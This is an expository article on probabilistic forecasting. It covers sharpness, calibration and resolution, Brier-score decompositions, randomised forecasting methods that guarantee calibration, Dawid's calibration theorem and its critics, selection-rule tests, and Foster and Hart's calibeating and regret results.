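A more refined forecaster tends to give more forecasts near 0 and 100 percent. This spread is called sharpness, and we can measure it before we know the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed the influential rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*.

For a quantity such as wind speed, a forecast is a whole probability distribution, and a sharp forecast is concentrated on a narrow range. A simulation compared four forecasters over 10,000 occasions. The first knew everything anyone could know in advance, the second always gave the long-run distribution, and the other two made deliberate errors. A standard check of calibration, which records where each outcome falls within the forecast distribution, gave nearly the same result for all four. The first two differ in sharpness, because the long-run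 distribution has twice the variance of the first forecaster's distributions.

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecasts are the ideal ones, but did not specify the kind of calibration. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) reports that Tsyplakov proved the conjecture in 2011 for bin-by-bin calibration.

For yes-or-no events, a calibrated forecaster's probabilities average to the base rate b, so their variance is the average of (p − b)². Since p equals f in every bin, this variance is also her resolution. For B, both are 0.06. Among calibrated forecasters of the same events, the one whose forecasts vary most therefore has the best Brier score.

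Which of two forecasters is sharper can depend on how spread is measured. The 0/50/100 forecaster's forecasts have the higher variance, 0.10 compared with 0.09 for the 20/80 forecaster, but the 20/80 forecaster's are further from the base rate on average, by 30 percentage points compared with 20.

Without calibration, sharpness can be just overconfidence. D always says 0 or 100 percent, and the variance of D's forecasts is 0.24, four times B's, although both have the same resolution. A forecaster who tosses a coin each morning to choose between 0 and 100 percent is even sharper, with a variance of 0.25, but in the long run his resolution is zero and his Brier score is 0.5. A calibrated forecaster's variance can't exceed the uncertainty, which is 0.21 here, so we could tell that neither D nor the coin tosser is calibrated without checking individual days.

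Pohle objects that the sharpness rule works only for perfectly calibrated forecasts, and proposes judging forecasters by calibration and resolution instead. A forecaster may have to accept some systematic error to use more information, and sharpness can't show whether doing so is worthwhile. In Pohle's main example, the outcome is the sum of a signal and an unpredictable disturbance, each with a variance of 1. The table below gives each forecaster's stated variance, where smaller means sharper. The other columns are based on the squared error of the forecast's centre, and the uncertainty is 2 throughout. The noisy version of the signal includes an error with a variance of 0.5.

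| Forecaster | Stated variance | Calibration error | Resolution | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the long-run distribution | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sees the signal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sees the signal but reverses its sign | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sees a noisy version and trusts it fully | 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Sees a noisy version and allows for the noise | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

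Three of these forecasters are equally sharp, but their errors range from 1 to 5. The one who learns to allow for the noise becomes more accurate but less sharp. Resolution stays at 0.67 because the available information hasn't changed.

Pohle also applied the split to forecasts of inflation and growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, and found no sign of miscalibration. The forecasts were much worse for the next quarter than for the current one because they had less resolution. Sharpness does have one practical advantage over resolution, which can only be estimated from a long record of outcomes.

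### Combining calibrated forecasters

Combining two calibrated forecasters doesn't necessarily produce a better one. DeGroot and Fienberg show that choosing one of the two at random each day keeps the forecasts calibrated, but the result can't be better than both of them. Averaging their forecasts can destroy calibration. If it rains on 30 percent of days, averaging the perfect forecaster's probabilities with the constant forecaster's gives 65 percent on every wet day and 15 percent on every dry day. These probabilities are too cautious, like the 75/25 forecaster's.

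DeGroot gives an example of two imprecise experts whose forecasts, taken together, are enough to tell whether it will rain. Each says either 25 or 75 percent. In every 16 days, both say 25 percent on one day and both say 75 percent on nine, and it rains on all ten. On the other six days they disagree, each giving the lower forecast on three, and it stays dry.

Both experts are calibrated. It rains on one of the four days when the first says 25 percent and on nine of the twelve when he says 75 percent, and the same is true of the second. They are therefore equally refined, and a listener who could hear only one would have no reason to prefer either. But it rains whenever the two agree and stays dry whenever they disagree, so a listener who hears both and notices this pattern can get a Brier score of 0. Averaging their forecasts gives 0.164, a little better than the 0.1875 that each expert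 gets alone.

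## Can a forecaster be calibrated without knowing anything?

Suppose a forecaster has forecast a 30 percent chance of rain on ten days and it rained on five of them, so her 30-percent bin is off by 20 percentage points. She is sure that the next seven days will be dry. If she still says 30 percent on those days and they stay dry, the bin will hold 5 wet days out of 17, or 29 percent, and her record will look almost perfectly calibrated. The table compares this with an honest forecast of 0 percent on the seven days.

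| Forecast on the seven dry days | Calibration error | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (honest) | 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.171 |
| 30% (misreported) | 0.000 | 0.208 | 0.208 |

Misreporting removes the forecaster's calibration error, but it mixes days she knew would be dry with days she was unsure about, and her Brier score gets worse. Dawid credits DeGroot with pointing out in 1979 that a forecaster might "cheat" in this way. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Seidenfeld concludes that a calibration score over a short run is improper because it gives forecasters an incentive to hedge.

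This forecaster at least knew which days would be dry. It is possible to be calibrated while knowing much less.

### Calibration whatever the weather

The climatological forecaster needs to know the base rate and needs the climate to stay the same. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can be calibrated without either. If he chooses his forecasts partly at random, he can make his calibration error as small as he likes in the long run, even if an opponent controls the weather and tries to make him miscalibrated.

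A forecaster cannot guarantee calibration without randomising. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. Every bin below 50 percent then holds only wet days, and every other bin holds only dry ones. Each stated probability is off by at least 50 points, so the squared calibration error is at least 0.25. The forecasts still separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, and a listener who noticed the pattern would always know whether to take an umbrella. Randomising the forecasts defeats this opponent even if he knows the forecaster's method, as long as he has to choose the weather before the forecast is drawn.

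*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against "Nature". If the forecaster knew the probabilities Nature was using, he could be nearly calibrated by rounding each day's chance of rain to the nearest number he is allowed to say. Because the game is finite and he could do well against any strategy he knew in advance, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that he also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them, without knowing which one Nature is using. For forecasts in multiples of 10 percent, the argument needs many more than 1,000 days.

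That proof shows that a method exists but doesn't provide one. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a method simple enough to run by hand. For each number he can forecast, the forecaster keeps a tally of the wet days in that bin minus the wet days expected if the number were right. If any number has a tally of zero, he forecasts that number. Otherwise, he finds two neighbouring numbers where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little. Such a pair always exists, because the 0-percent bin can't have too little rain and the 100-percent bin can't have too much. He then picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their tallies.

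Suppose he has said 40 percent on 20 days, 10 of them wet, and 50 percent on 20 days, 6 of them wet. The tallies are +2 and −4, so he says 40 percent with probability 2/3 and 50 percent with probability 1/3. Rain would move the first tally away from zero or the second toward it, depending on which forecast he gave, and a dry day would do the opposite. To a first approximation, the sum of the squared tallies rises by 0.27 on average, whether it rains or not. If he didn't randomize, the sum would rise by 2.4 if he said 40 percent and it rained, or by 4 if he said 50 percent and it stayed dry. The 0.27 comes from the distance between 40 and 50 percent, so a finer scale makes it smaller. With multiples of 10 percent, a slight variant of the method keeps the average gap between forecasts and frequencies to about 5 points in the long run.

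The forecaster needs little randomness. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, had already found a method that chooses randomly only between neighbouring values, so that it "only hides the last digit of the forecast". Foster and Hart think "backcasting" would be a better name for this kind of forecasting, since the forecaster uses each new forecast to offset past errors, not to predict tomorrow.

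A forecaster who doesn't randomise can still pass Foster and Hart's slightly looser test, which lets nearly equal forecasts share bins. Against the opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent, he could alternate between 49.9 and 50 percent. It would then rain on half the days, which is close to what he forecast.

### Expecting to be calibrated

Dawid's 1982 theorem also requires no forecasting skill, but it concerns what a forecaster believes about his record rather than the record itself. It applies to a coherent forecaster, one whose beliefs about all future weather obey the laws of probability. An examiner chooses which days to test him on, using only information he had the day before. She can't use the day's own weather, because she could then pick only dry days. If the test goes on forever, the forecaster assigns probability 1 to the gap between the share of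 test days that are wet and his average forecast for those days shrinking to zero.

The proof starts from the error on each day, y − p. Given everything the forecaster knows when he states p, he expects this error to be zero on average. To him, the running total of his errors is therefore like the winnings of a gambler who makes only fair bets, which mathematicians call a martingale. Dawid divides the error on the nth test day by n before adding it to the total. The variance of a single outcome is at most 1/4, so the variance of the total never exceeds

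¼ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41.

A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite limit, so by a standard lemma the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that he thinks has a 50 percent chance of being too low, and for years it is too low on 80 percent of days. To remain coherent, he has to attribute this to bad luck and not correct his forecasts to allow for it. Dawid held that nobody should give probability zero to something that might well happen, and the result made him less confident in the theory of coherence.

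Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's article, accepted the theorem but pointed out that coherence requires very little. Someone who is sure it will rain on every odd day and no even day is coherent, and is also certain that he is calibrated. Kadane expected that such a person would soon see an event he had thought impossible. *The calibration question* (1984) also defends coherence, arguing that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. A forecaster with a bad record may reasonably blame some of it on luck, but has to weigh that against the possibility that he knew too little.

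Dawid thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that some set of coherent beliefs would be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none would. For any coherent forecaster, Oakes describes a climate where the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. For example, the chance of rain is 80 percent after a forecast of 30 percent, and 30 percent after a forecast of 70. Foster and Vohra's forecaster escapes this result because he chooses his forecasts partly at random, and the weather can't depend on a random choice he hasn't made yet.

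Dawid could reply that coherent forecasters whose methods a computer could run give the most troublesome sequences a total probability of zero. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), answers by measuring the size of a set of sequences in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. By this topological measure, any given forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences. Roughly, whatever the weather has been so far, it could continue in a way that spoils the forecaster's calibration again.

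### Testing on selected days

Letting an examiner choose the days makes calibration harder to achieve. Suppose the chance of rain is 80 percent after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one, so that half of all days are wet in the long run. A forecaster who starts out knowing nothing states

(wet days so far + 1) / (days so far + 2)

each morning. Dawid uses this rule as an example. It is what a coherent forecaster would say if he believed that every day had the same unknown chance of rain, and at first thought all values of that chance equally likely. His forecasts settle near 50 percent, and he passes the ordinary test. But on the days after rain he still says about 50 percent, and it rains on 80 percent of them.

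Another forecaster looks at yesterday's weather and says 80 or 20 percent. She is calibrated both on all days and on the days after rain, and her Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, against his 0.25. A test on selected days therefore detects some of the poor sorting that the ordinary test misses. It could also catch the forecaster who said 30 percent on days she knew would be dry, if the examiner picked days using the information that made her sure.

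Testing a few selections of days is not enough, as an example from Foster and Vohra's 2011 review shows. The weather always alternates between two dry days and two wet ones, while the forecaster says 50 percent every day. He passes on odd days, on even days and on days after rain, since half the days in each group are wet. But he fails if the examiner picks the days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains on them, or every fourth day, because the weather on those days is always the same.

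According to *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), Dawid's 1985 article takes this to its limit by requiring calibration on every selection of days that a computer program could make, and two forecasters who both achieve this must approximately agree on all but a finite number of days. Suppose one forecaster kept stating a probability at least 10 percentage points higher than the other's. The examiner could pick exactly those days. The two average forecasts for those days would differ by at least 10 points, so they could not both match the frequency of rain. Dawid suggests treating the values the forecasters agree on as the correct, objective probabilities for that sequence of weather. These depend on the information the forecasters use, so someone who only looks at yesterday's weather need not agree with someone who has satellite pictures.

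A forecaster can pass even a demanding test of this kind without knowing anything at the start. In *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (2003), Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra construct a forecasting scheme that passes on any list of selection rules, however the weather turns out. The list can be infinite, as long as the rules can be numbered one by one, so it can include every rule that a computer could apply. But to pass on the days after rain in the first climate, the scheme has to learn from the record to forecast about 80 percent on those days. By then its forecasts are informative, though the guarantee doesn't set a date by which this will happen.

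Foster and Vohra also report a more general theorem by Sandroni. It covers any test that gives a verdict after a finite number of days and is very likely to pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities. For each such test, some randomised method is just as likely to pass, whatever the weather. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a forecaster can treat a random choice among several tests as one test. The theorem is about tests that pass or fail a single forecaster, so people can still compare two forecasters' Brier scores on the same days.

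### Gaining calibration without losing information

A real expert who used one of these methods to guarantee calibration would have to ignore what she knows about the weather. In *Calibeating*, which appeared in a journal in 2023 and in a corrected version in March 2026, Foster and Hart show how to avoid this. Each time she states a number, a listener replaces it with the frequency of rain on the *previous* days when she stated it. In the long run, the listener's Brier score is no worse than her refinement score. The calibration error disappears, and the benefit of her sorting remains. This holds for any weather and any forecasts, even if the frequency in a bin keeps drifting. (The error they corrected was in an appendix about a different method.)

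Using the past average because the final frequencies are unknown adds only a small penalty. On the nth day in a bin, the squared error of the past average exceeds that day's contribution to the variance by 1/n of the squared error, which is at most 1/n because the squared error can't exceed 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is at most ln n + 1, so the average extra penalty over n days is at most (ln n + 1)/n, which is below 0.008 after 1,000 days.

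In the alternating climate, with rain on odd days only, this method takes the 75/25 forecaster's Brier score from 0.0625 to almost 0, and the always-wrong forecaster's from 1 to almost 0. It can't improve the score of the forecaster who always says 50 percent, because all his forecasts fall in one bin. The method also works on several forecasters at once, if the listener keeps a separate record for each combination of forecasts. With DeGroot's two experts, who each say 25 or 75 percent, the listener would learn that it rains only when they agree, and the score would again approach 0.

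The corrected forecasts need not be calibrated. Suppose a listener applies the method to the man who always says 50 percent in the alternating climate. Before each odd day after the first, exactly half of the past days were wet, so the corrected forecast is 50 percent, and it rains. Before each even day, slightly more than half were wet, so the forecast is slightly above 50 percent, and it stays dry. The Brier score is still close to 0.25, but someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50 percent will have it on every dry day and almost no wet ones. Foster and Hart give a second, randomised method that avoids this because its forecasts are calibrated.

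### What calibration guarantees

Calibration protects people from *regret*, which that unlucky listener's losses illustrate. Suppose carrying the umbrella is a loss of 5 and getting soaked is a loss of 10. He loses 7.5 a day on average. If he had carried it when the forecast was exactly 50 percent and left it at home when the forecast was higher, he would have lost only 2.5. His regret is the difference, 5 a day. In general, regret is what someone lost by taking the forecasts at face value minus the least they could have lost, in hindsight, by following a fixed rule that assigns a decision to each forecast.

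In the 2026 paper, Foster and Hart show that regret is a calibration error. Each person's possible losses define a proper scoring rule, and their regret equals the calibration part of that score. Forecasts are therefore calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule if and only if nobody with bounded gains and losses has any long-run regret from acting on them. Ordinary calibration is enough for this. The calibration part of any bounded proper score is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier score's calibration error, so it goes to zero when that error does. The logarithmic score is not bounded, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

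Beating a forecaster's Brier score offers no such guarantee for other scores, since different proper scores can rank the same two forecasters differently.

Calibration therefore lets people use forecasts without studying the forecaster. Foster and Hart describe a traveller who lands in a new city and hears the chance of rain. If the local forecasts are calibrated, he can apply his usual rule for carrying an umbrella, whether his threshold is 20 or 99 percent. If they are not, he has to know the forecaster's past record to understand what "70 percent" means there. They also describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was badly calibrated, so the staff who placed orders had learned to buy more than it suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the company lost money until the staff stopped adjusting.

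Zero regret doesn't mean the forecasts are useful. In the alternating climate, the listener who heard "50 percent" every day and always carried his umbrella had no regret, but he lost twice as much as the listener with perfect forecasts. Regret only compares ways of using the same forecasts, so it doesn't include the losses that better forecasts would have prevented.
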